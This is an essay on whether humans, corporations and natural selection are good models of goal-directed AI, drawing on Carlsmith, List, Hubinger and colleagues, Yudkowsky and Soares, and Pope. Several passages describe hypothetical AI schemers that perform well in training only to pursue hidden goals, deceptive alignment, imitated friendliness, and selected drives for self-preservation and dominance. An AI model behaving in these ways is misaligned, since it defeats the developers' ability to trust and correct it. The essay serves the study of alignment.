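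Carlsmith places humans somewhere between agents that reason explicitly and agents that rely on shortcuts. Humans can reason about how to do a task they have never seen before and often do a decent job the first time. But someone may not want a cookie until they pass the jar and find their hand already in it. An experienced bond trader may rely on instincts that work better than reasoning carefully about every trade, but would fail in cryptocurrency. Explicit reasoning is more useful in varied environments, while shortcuts are more useful when an agent must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. He therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI systems to remain messy to some degree.

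He illustrates one consequence with two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal welfare. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror will distract him and his compassion will make him handle the animals too gently. Arguments about scheming often assume that a schemer would perform as well in training as a system that wanted to do the task. If values and abilities mix in AI systems as they do in Bob, the schemer might perform worse. Training might also have to change much more than a goal slot to turn an honest system into a schemer.

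The example can't establish that AI systems are like Bob. Carlsmith points out that spies serve governments they despise and that some people work at hedge funds only to give the money away. He doesn't think messiness makes a system safe either, since humans are messy and still seek power. But he considers it a leading possibility that the field has relied too much on expected-utility maximisers and total utilitarians as models of AI thinking, and so may be substantially misguided about neural networks that nobody understands. Evidence from human choices gives that worry some support, because it shows that the most capable agents we know well are not expected-utility maximisers.

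### One body, one life and a great deal of text

Most people bring social instincts to anything they do, and others rely on this without noticing. For example, a con artist may give himself away by seeming nervous or guilty. An AI system without such instincts could lack scruples and also show none of these signs, so experience in judging people's characters may be of little use in judging it.

A person also has one body and one continuous life. Bratman's policies help to unify that life, but an operator can run a thousand copies of the same network, pause one for a month or replace the network halfway through a task. The human fear of death is therefore a poor guide to what such a system would protect. Switching it off might mean ending one run, deleting every copy of the network or retraining it to pursue a different goal. Omohundro's argument applies only to changes that would interfere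 with the system's goal. It gives a system no reason to prolong a run if the system predicts that another copy will finish the job.

The human example is most misleading when a system produces fluent text, because people readily see motives in things that have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1944 study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, which found that people describe even moving shapes in terms of what the shapes want and believe. This tendency is far stronger with a language model, because the model learned from text in which people express their own wants.

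Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it suggests a better test of a model's desires than what the model says. If a stated desire motivates a system, changing whether an action would satisfy that desire should change what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman ran a test of this kind, a writing competition in which models did no better when competing for outcomes they preferred.

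## Corporations

People's choices do not closely match those of the utility maximiser in economic theory. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) suggests that a profit-maximising firm may come closer than any individual does. He also holds that some organised groups, including corporations, courts and states, are agents in their own right. The law already treats a corporation as a person that can own property and sign contracts.

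For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. In a firm, sales forecasts might be states of the first kind and annual targets states of the second. He argues that economists can't make sense of what firms do without ascribing goals to them, and that this gives us a provisional reason to think the goals are real, the same kind of reason we have for accepting gravity. He doesn't count every group as an agent, however, and thinks that when workers strike together, their agency remains individual.

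One objection is that "the firm wants higher profits" is just shorthand for what its managers want. The best reply begins with the example of a court.

### Verdicts that most judges reject

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which are due only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Broken (q) | Damages (p and q) |
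|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q", so the court can't follow the majority on all three questions and remain consistent. If it votes only on damages, the defendant wins by two to one, although majorities accept both grounds for damages. If it votes on p and q separately and infers the verdict from the results, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think the defendant should win.

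This is the discursive dilemma. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit used general results of this kind to argue that a group's view on a question generally depends, in a complicated way, on its members' views on everything relevant, and not only on their views on that question. A consistent group may even hold a view that none of its members shares. Suppose damages also require that the claim arrived on time, and each judge denies a different one of the three conditions. Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the court awards damages that all three judges would refuse.

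The dilemma is a good reason not to equate a group's view with the result of a poll. But it doesn't prove that the group is an agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the court's procedure to the same votes. Whether the court is an agent depends on List's other conditions, especially whether it acts on its conclusions.

List extends the idea to AI by describing group agents as AI systems that run on social hardware instead of electronic hardware. Both combine information from many sources and have to keep the results consistent. But he notes that people make up a group, whereas they usually only design and start an AI system, which may then act with little or no human participation. The comparison is most useful for groups of cooperating AI agents, which could also reach a verdict that none of their members supports.

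### Who sets the price?

Kenton and colleagues use a firm's pricing to introduce the adaptation test, and a worked case shows how hard it can be to say what has adapted. Suppose each unit costs a firm 10 to make, and at a price of p it can sell 100 − 2p units. Its profit is

(p − 10)(100 − 2p)

Profit is zero at a price of 10, where the firm makes nothing on each sale, and at 50, where nobody buys. It is highest halfway between them, at 30, where the firm sells 40 units and earns 20 × 40 = 800.

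Now suppose customers become more sensitive to price, so that the firm can sell only 100 − 4p units. The most profitable price falls to 17.50, at which the firm sells 30 units and earns 7.50 × 30 = 225. If it kept its price at 30, it would sell nothing, because nobody buys at 25 or above. A firm that cuts its price when it learns of the change passes the test.

But perhaps a manager read the sales figures and did the calculation, in which case she passes the test too. One way to distinguish her contribution from the firm's is to replace her. If her successor makes the same change because the firm's reports and procedures bring the information to whoever has the job, the firm's organisation explains the adaptation better than her own aims do.

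Another way is to change her pay. Suppose demand is at its original level and the firm starts paying her a share of revenue. Revenue is p(100 − 2p), which peaks at 1,250 when the price is 25. At a price of 30, it is 1,200. If she moves the price to 25, the firm's profit before her pay falls to 15 × 50 = 750. The customers have not changed, so the new price is evidence that she is pursuing her own income.

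Prices in a market can also shift when neither the firm nor the manager adapts. Suppose there are many firms, each the only seller in its own town, with fixed costs of 200 and a price that it never changes. At first, any firm charging between about 13 and 47 covers its costs. After the change in demand, only those charging between 15 and 20 do. The others close, and the remaining prices are near 17.50. Competition has acted as a form of selection, so the market passes the test even though the individual firms fail it. An economist could check whether prices move before firms start to close.

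### "Very old, very slow" AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross thinks that artificial intelligence arrived centuries ago. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude you broke the Future*, he called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He argued that although their stated goals differ, from making cars to selling life insurance, they share an implicit goal of generating revenue, because companies that fail to do so go bust or become part of a larger company. He compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Companies usually pursue revenue by selling things, but sometimes they try to change their surroundings, including the law, so that money reaches them anyway. The people inside, even chief executives, are replaceable, like cells in a body.

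In the same month, another science fiction writer, Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI tasked with picking strawberries. Chiang thought that technology executives who feared such a machine had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", as quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017). In a passage reproduced in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he found it ironic to hear calls for friendly AI from a society that had done nothing to align the goals of Facebook and Amazon with the public good.

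This argument is right that an organisation can do harm by pursuing a measure such as revenue or profit, whatever its employees value. But "maximiser" is too strong a word. In the pricing example, every firm that charges between 15 and 20 survives, including those that could earn more. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* similarly observes that companies sometimes act as if they wished to survive and sometimes as if their executives were lazy.

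People also draw different conclusions from the comparison. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes three in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* Some people conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly. Others conclude that misaligned superintelligence can't be very bad, since corporations have helped make people much richer. A third group hopes to learn to control AI by studying how society controls companies. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimizers, but warns against taking the likeness too far.

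### What companies can't do

Companies can be superhuman at work that people can divide up. Boeing designs a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But Arbital points out that a company the size of Microsoft, asked to play Go in 2010, would have done little better than its strongest player.

Miles uses a simple model to show why adding people to a team helps less and less. Each person suggests an idea whose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the team keeps the best one. The best of 100 ideas then averages about 150, and the best of 1,000 about 165, so 900 extra people add only 15 points. (Miles reads averages of about 125 and 135 from his own simulation, which would fit a standard deviation nearer 10, but the returns still diminish.) Even these gains are optimistic, because people tend to have similar ideas and someone has to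 recognise the best one. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in one game looked like a mistake to human experts, and a committee of Go players would probably have rejected it, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move.

A company's speed is similarly limited, because adding people only speeds up work that can be divided among them. Ten people can add up a list of 1,000 numbers faster than one, because each can take 100, but they can't divide up a simulation in which every second depends on the one before. A company can therefore do an enormous amount of work while reacting slowly, and Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies. A computer system might both work through large tasks quickly and react quickly.

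Arbital adds that companies consist of people with human values. Even a tobacco company's staff might balk at turning everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. This is a good reason to doubt that a company would exterminate humanity, but those values offer less protection against ordinary harm, as the tobacco example shows. Employees may see only their own part of the work, and a company's procedures can produce a decision that few of them would have made.

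Companies and AI systems also grow differently. A growing company has to hire and train people who bring their own aims, whereas an AI system with more computing power could run perfectly coordinated copies of itself. In the adaptation example, a manager's pay drew her away from the firm's goal. A company with a thousand managers has this problem with each of them, which limits how single-mindedly it can pursue any goal.

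Arbital concludes that calling corporations superintelligences confuses a marginal case with a typical one. It also objects to people who say corporations are "the real danger" without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely. Stross did address this, saying he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon. Language-model agents have since made that view harder to defend.

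### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied misalignment inside companies for decades as the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may want something else. Ideally, the principal would write a complete contract that set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this is routinely impossible. People can't foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't intend it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

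A reward function for an AI system has gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat misspecified rewards as normal and plan for them. They acknowledge that a human worker has her own goals, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But the system and its designer can still end up working against each other when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

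Economic theory also explains why a stronger incentive can make things worse. Teachers paid according to test results may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, and mechanics paid for each repair may tell customers that cars in good condition need work. Economists have shown that it can be better to weaken or remove the reward for what can be measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might need a weaker reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving can have an effect.

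Another solution is to "sell the firm to the agent". The owner in the pricing example could charge the manager a fixed sum and let her keep the profit, and she would then choose a price of 30. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to give it people's true utility function, which is the original difficulty. Profit is only a proxy for what the public wants from a company, so even a manager with perfect incentives might pollute a river.

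Real contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. They don't think designers can just list the norms, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

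Language models make part of this proposal look more practical than it did in 2018, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people consider acceptable. But the worker knows the norm and also has reasons to follow it. A model that can explain why vases matter has such reasons only if its training also gave it them.

### Punishing a company

The law gives companies such reasons mainly through liability. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap. He would fill it by holding the company itself responsible, for example by targeting its assets or its permission to operate.

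List expects similar gaps when autonomous AI systems cause harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care. He proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways.

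Liability for developers and operators seems the more promising half of the proposal, because punishing a company affects people. A fine costs shareholders money, and a prosecution can send a director to prison. Arbital gives the example of a company that arranges the murder of a rival's chief executive. The company might benefit, but the people organising the murder would bear most of the legal risk, so they would have a strong reason to refuse. An AI system has no salary or family, and it would respond to a fine only if losing money interfered with its goal.

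### When institutions need fewer people

To keep his comparison simple, Miles assumed that companies don't use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens as companies use more AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly, though less visibly, because these systems depend on human work and thought. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. For example, companies produce coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mostly with money they earn by working.

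If AI replaces most of that work, this support weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that hands them to faster systems. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that software may soon supply, which makes further replacement easier. A state that raises its revenue by taxing AI profits needs its citizens' work and cooperation less, while companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. In the milder version, people remain prosperous but have little influence over where the economy goes. In the more extreme version, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

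A company run mostly by AI would lack several of the protections that critics of the corporate analogy rely on. It would no longer be limited to human speed, would have few employees who might refuse an order, and could expand by copying its best AI workers.

How likely this is depends on how completely AI replaces people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Many states spend heavily on pensioners, which is some evidence that institutions can keep serving people whose work they don't need. But pensioners vote, and most once worked and have relatives who still do, so they aren't a close precedent for a population that nobody needs to employ.

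Kulveit and colleagues' argument, unlike Stross's, doesn't require a corporation to be an agent. They call a social system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, whether or not the system has goals. An economy could therefore drift away from human interests even if List is wrong about group agency and every AI system in it does exactly what its owner asks.

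## Natural selection

In natural selection, an inherited trait becomes more common because the organisms that have it leave more offspring. Biologists sometimes reason about natural selection as if it were a designer. Alignment researchers more often treat it as a training process, and see the difference between what it selected for and what people want as a warning about AI.

Competition between firms is only partly like natural selection. In the pricing example, competition eliminated the firms that charged too much or too little, but Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evolution needs copying as well as variation and selection. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical bacteria, whereas an excellent company may set up a new one that is quite unlike it.

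The Price equation, which bears the name of the population geneticist George Price, describes how selection changes a population. In its simplest form, which assumes that offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness (here, the number of offspring it leaves) and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

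Suppose half the animals in a population have thick fur (z = 1) and leave 3 offspring each, while the other half (z = 0) leave 1 each. The average fitness is 2 and the average of w × z is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the average fitness gives a change of 0.25, so the share with thick fur rises from 0.50 to 0.75. If nothing else changes, it reaches 0.90 one generation later.

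Every quantity in the equation describes the current generation, and nothing in the process represents the future, so selection can lead a population to an outcome that a planner would have avoided. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes an example from a biology textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Suppose that when bushes are common, a bush leaves 3 offspring and a rare tree leaves 4, and that when trees are common, a tree leaves 2 and a rare bush in their shade leaves 1. Trees take over, and the average number of offspring falls from 3 to 2 because each tree uses energy to grow a trunk that no longer gives it an advantage over its neighbours.

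### What "Mother Nature" had in mind

Natural selection does surprisingly well on the adaptation test. Most peppered moths in England were once pale, which hid them from birds. When soot blackened some cities, dark moths became more common there, and when the air cleared, pale ones returned. The population adapted while each moth kept its colour and followed a fixed "policy", much as a training process can adapt when the frozen network it produces can't. But the population adapted only because birds ate the moths that stood out, and nothing compared the two colours in advance.

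Dennett went further and defended asking what "Mother Nature" had in mind when she designed an organ. He agreed that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. But hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, so there is a reason for hearts even if nobody ever thought of it. Similarly, an enzyme that corrects mistakes in protein production exists because of those mistakes, even though it has no notion of a mistake. A purely physical description would miss these reasons, just as Dennett's Martians would miss the pattern in human behaviour.

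Dennett gave an example of what the method can discover. Many animals, from fish to people, have circuits that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg asked what such a circuit would be for and noticed that almost nothing in nature looks symmetrical except another animal facing the viewer. The signal therefore means roughly that someone is looking at you. Dennett accepted that when two accounts of a trait's function fit equally well, no further fact settles which is right.

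The philosopher Samir Okasha is more cautious. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, Wilson explains that Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating selection itself as one. A biologist who describes spines as a cactus's strategy for surviving plant-eating animals is treating the organism as an agent. Okasha thinks this is justified when an organism has "unity of purpose", meaning its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its own fitness. He argues that treating selection as the agent often goes too far, and there is no general proof that selection maximizes fitness.

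Organisms don't always have unity of purpose. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the male parts sterile because this helps those genes reach the next generation. Sterility makes sense as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson objects that purposes are rarely completely unified, in people or in plants, so the condition can't draw a sharp line. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken Okasha's point about selection. Selection has even less unity, since it favours both the mitochondrial genes and the plant's other genes, which they work against.

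Dennett's method is a good way to explain what a trait is for, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that selection had one overall goal and that people failed to adopt it.

### Fitness as a measure and as a target

Inclusive genetic fitness is the usual candidate for natural selection's overall goal. It counts the gene copies an organism passes on through its own offspring, plus the copies of the same genes that it helps relatives pass on. Sotala argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not selection's goal.

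He imagines breeding moths to be pale. Suppose colour depends on one gene with a pale version and a dark version. Of 100 moths, 36 have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder keeps every moth that looks pale enough, which turns out to be all 36 of the first group, 36 of the mixed group and 8 of the dark group. Each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene:

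- the 120 pale copies in the original population leave 5,400 copies, a fitness of 45
- the 80 dark copies leave 2,600, a fitness of 32.5

The pale version's share rises from 0.600 to 0.675. The breeder wanted pale moths, but the two fitness figures measure only how much the choices favoured paleness, so the arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this view. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness. But Jeler reports in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* that philosophers use both kinds of definition, so the word "selection" alone doesn't settle the matter.

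A reader in the discussion of Sotala's post replied that selection by birds and selection by breeders have different causes. A breeder first chooses a colour, and that choice determines fitness. In the wild, selection favours dark moths in one period and pale moths in another, depending on which survive better at the time. Because selection favours survival and reproduction in both periods, reproduction describes its long-term target better than any colour does.

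Another reader explained why organisms don't pursue fitness itself. A dragonfly's brain is too small to understand the idea, and a larger one would be a burden. For most of human history, people who tried to calculate their fitness would probably have made so many mistakes that they did worse than people who simply liked food and loved their children. Selecting for fitness therefore means selecting for whatever simple traits happen to promote it. The same is true of AI training, as Turner argued about reward. Replacing "fitness" with a list of traits doesn't remove the problem.

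### Learned optimizers

The alignment argument uses natural selection as a precedent. Selection "trained" our ancestors to reproduce, but it produced people who want other things and use contraception. Training an AI system to do what we want may likewise produce a system that wants something else.

Dennett described a similar gap with a story about a robot. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century goes into hibernation inside a robot built to protect them until 2401. Because the sleeper can't supervise it, the robot has to make its own plans, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, Dennett compared people to the robot and their genes to the sleeper, and noted that people's interests may diverge from those of their genes.

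Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) formalized the alignment argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. This definition excludes thermostats. Training is a search of this kind through possible settings of a network, and they call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also searches in this way, it is a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", with its own objective.

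| | Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | natural selection | the training algorithm |
| Base objective | inclusive genetic fitness | reward, or low error |
| Learned optimizer | a human brain | a network that plans |
| Learned objective | what people want | whatever training happened to produce |

Developers write the base objective but not the learned one, which is an objective that worked well enough in training. Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as matching the learned objective to the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to match the base objective to what the developers want.

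"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things instead, much as the CoinRun agent later learned to run to the end of the level rather than to the coin. A more worrying possibility, called deceptive alignment, is that a learned optimizer understands the base objective and pursues it only as a means to its own goal.

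Hubinger and colleagues called the evolutionary example "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They pointed out that most organisms, such as plants, carry out fixed responses and don't search for anything. Even as an existence proof, the example is inexact, because their definition requires an explicit objective, and people's goals are often too complicated to fit that description.

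### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky has used the evolutionary example for many years. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why evolution didn't create beings who cared only about genetic fitness. Such beings would avoid sex with birth control and give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. Soares later added that our ancestors couldn't reason about fitness at all, and that when people became able to, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness.

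The example returns in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title, "You Don't Get What You Train For", states the lesson the book draws from it. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the book, describes the example as the book's main argument that current training methods can't produce an aligned system.

The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, discusses how training differs from evolution. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's error and adjusts all the parameters together. Like natural selection, gradient descent blindly changes a system's internals until its outward behaviour is right. But in evolution, a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, has to encode a whole brain, while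 gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of parameters.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference makes matters worse. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simple way to get that benefit. A network can store an enormous number of conversational patterns and can imitate friendship without feeling it, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. They also doubt that evolution would produce human values a second time, even if it started again from jellyfish.

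This is a reasonable warning against assuming that an AI system trained on human text will share human motives. It also weakens the original analogy, because if friendship depended on the size of the genome and the circumstances of early primates, so did what people ended up wanting, and human history is a poor guide to the goals a network will learn.

### Pope's objection

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the analogy between evolution and AI training fails because the two are organized differently. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Proponents of this scenario often point to human progress, which has been far faster than evolution.

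Pope explains that speed as follows:

1. Brains learn much faster than genomes change. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step.
2. In most animals, death erases what each individual has learned, so only the slow genetic changes accumulate.
3. Human culture got around this. Even if only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.
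4. AI developers don't train billions of small learners and then delete them. They spend most of their computing power on training one large model, so they have no similar reserve of wasted learning to release.

He also argues that modern people behave differently from their ancestors because they learned from different data, not because one trained system pursues the wrong goal when its surroundings change. People keep learning all their lives, so someone born today is a new training run in a new environment. Supporters of the analogy instead treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment.

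The argument about goals is a convincing objection to a direct comparison with CoinRun, in which researchers moved the coin after training had ended. But the innate drives that determine what a brain finds rewarding are the same in both human environments. A liking for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce, but it harms people who can easily buy it at a supermarket. This resembles an AI reward function that stops tracking what its designer wanted. Pope's account places the mismatch in the reward rather than in the trained system, but developers still have to worry about it.

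His conclusion that evolution provides no evidence at all is harder to defend. He compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn nothing from the fact that those cars explode. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanism is never exactly the same. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* rejects the claim that other animals lose everything they learn. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. If other animals had culture too, something else must help to explain why only human abilities grew so quickly. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Charlie Steiner adds that future systems may learn a lot on their own after training, which would make them more like evolved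 brains.

Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so selection does slowly what gradient descent does by direct calculation. This supports comparing how the two processes optimize, but it doesn't answer Pope's objection that selection optimizes genomes, while gradient descent optimizes the parameters of the mind itself.

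### Whether people changed their goals

Sotala argues that people mostly still want what selection made them want. The desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because a baby dies unless someone wants to care for it. Limiting the number of children is also not a modern idea. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children are useful workers, have more children than foragers do. In a 2022 survey, 78 per cent of people either had children or wanted them.

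On this view, selection gave people several desires and a way of weighing them against each other, and both still work. Sotala is cautiously hopeful, because selection kept changing which traits it favoured, while developers can train an AI system for the same goal throughout. If people have kept to a mixture of goals, a system trained that way for one goal might be more reliable.

The reader who defended reproduction as the target accepted most of these facts but disagreed with the conclusion. The reader replied that the argument requires only that old desires have new consequences, not that new desires appear, and that abstract desires can have drastically new consequences. Nobody in the ancestral environment could try to eradicate a disease, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, all of them ancient, later led people to organize internationally and eliminate smallpox. Sotala answered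 that an ancient audience would have understood the motive and might have cheered the doctors.

In the same exchange, Sotala separated two claims that he thought people often confuse. He accepted the weaker one, that once a process has created a goal, the goal works in its own way even when it no longer serves its original purpose. He rejected the stronger claim that the human record gives us good reason to expect an AI system's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable. His opponent replied that the weaker claim is enough for the argument.

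The example of natural selection is enough to justify checking whether a system's goals stay the same in new situations, but not to predict a catastrophe, which also depends on what those goals are and how much power the system has.

### Counting people

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, arguing that humans are a success even by evolution's standard. Our supposedly misaligned drives led to industrial civilization and rapid population growth, and it isn't clear that people who cared more about reproducing would have become more numerous. Most people also want there to be future people much like themselves.

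The population figures, though impressive, don't measure selection. In the Price equation, a trait spreads when those who have it leave more offspring than others in the same population. If everyone leaves 10 offspring, the population grows rapidly, but selection doesn't make any trait more common. The relevant figures would be how many offspring people with different desires leave. Someone who cared only about passing on genes would donate eggs or sperm as often as clinics allowed, and hardly anyone does. Birth rates have also fallen below replacement level in many countries, although nobody knows how long this will last.

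The post's point about motives is better, since pursuing a goal directly isn't always the best way to achieve it. But this doesn't help AI developers much, because they would want a system to care about the intended result, not just to have produced it so far for other reasons.

A common objection is that evolution has no goals, so nothing can be misaligned with it. One reader of the post replied that gradient descent has no goals either. This is a fair answer about the mechanism, but AI developers do have goals, and they can look at what training has produced and change it.

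The response to the 2025 book builds on this difference, proposing that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder has a result in mind and can stop when the animals turn out wrong. But breeding has its own version of the problem, because selecting for how something looks also preserves whatever looks the same. Sotala's moth example happens to illustrate this. The breeder chose 80 moths for looking pale, and 44 of them carried at least one dark copy of the gene.

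### Possibility, likelihood, direction and size

The evolutionary example does show that an optimization process can reliably favour a result and still produce something that doesn't pursue it. *Natural selection vs gradient descent* draws a similarly modest conclusion about reward and notes that other examples would support it equally well. Experiments with trained agents now provide better examples, because they involve the relevant kind of training.

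The likelihood of a mismatch depends on details that differ between evolution and AI development, such as how varied the training is and whether anyone checks the result. Humans are also only one example, chosen because they are interesting. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which don't have goals that could be mismatched in this way.

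The direction of the mismatch is even harder to transfer to AI. As Zador and LeCun argued, people owe their survival instinct to evolutionary pressure, which a network in training doesn't normally face. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection too, and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich criticize this argument in *The Selfish Machine*. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in survival and reproduction, and AI systems could easily meet those conditions. But which traits spread would depend on who decides which systems to copy. If customers and developers keep the systems that obey them, selection will favour obedience, or at least the appearance of it.

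The size of the mismatch depends on what one compares people with. A childless woman who spends her life caring for other people's children may have failed almost completely in terms of fitness, because she has left no genes of her own, but her behavior is quite normal given the desires that selection gave her ancestors.

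## How the eight cases compare and whether the field shares one

The table below compares the eight cases on the five questions that apply to any supposed agent.

| Case | What is the agent? | Where is its goal? | Does it plan? | Does it adapt when its actions have new effects? | How far does its goal extend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the device, or the device and its designers | in the dial setting | no | only if its designers change it | to the latest sensor reading |
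| Chess engine | the program when it plays one side | in the rules and the evaluation function | yes, by search | yes, if someone edits its rules | to the end of the game |
| AlphaZero | the finished program, or the program and its training | in the rules and what the network learned | yes, by search | partly, and more fully with retraining | to the end of the game |
| Gridworld agent | the trained policy, or the training process | in the reward, or in what the policy learned | some do | usually only with retraining | to the end of the episode |
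| Language-model agent | the network, the character or the running system | in the request, the record and trained dispositions | often, in words | often, if someone tells it | usually to the end of the task |
| Human | the person | in desires, plans and policies | sometimes | usually, if someone tells them | from the next meal to later generations |
| Corporation | the organisation, or its managers | in targets, procedures and pay | yes, through its staff | usually, but slowly | across years and changes of staff |
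| Natural selection | the population, or nothing | nowhere, or in reproduction | no | yes, over generations | to the current generation |

Humans have the most obvious boundary. In most of the other cases, the agent could be a device or some larger process that shaped it, and whether the agent adapts depends on that choice. The human example probably appeals to people partly because they don't first have to decide what counts as the agent.

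Planning, adaptation and far-reaching goals don't always go together. A chess engine plans more thoroughly than most people do, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the game. Natural selection adapts without planning. Having one of these features is therefore weak evidence that a system has the others.

### Five tests of goal-directedness

People who try to define goal-directedness keep returning to five requirements. They mostly use them to judge definitions, but we can also apply them to systems:

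- The goal is restricted. Someone can state it without listing everything the system does, which rules out Shah's function.
- The goal has explanatory value. Ascribing it to the system predicts behaviour more accurately, or with less effort, than a mechanical account does.
- The behaviour generalizes. When the surroundings change, the system finds another way to pursue the goal.
- The system is far-sighted. It takes account of distant consequences.
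- The system is competent. It needs only a minimum of ability to count as having the goal, but a more goal-directed system pursues its goal more efficiently.

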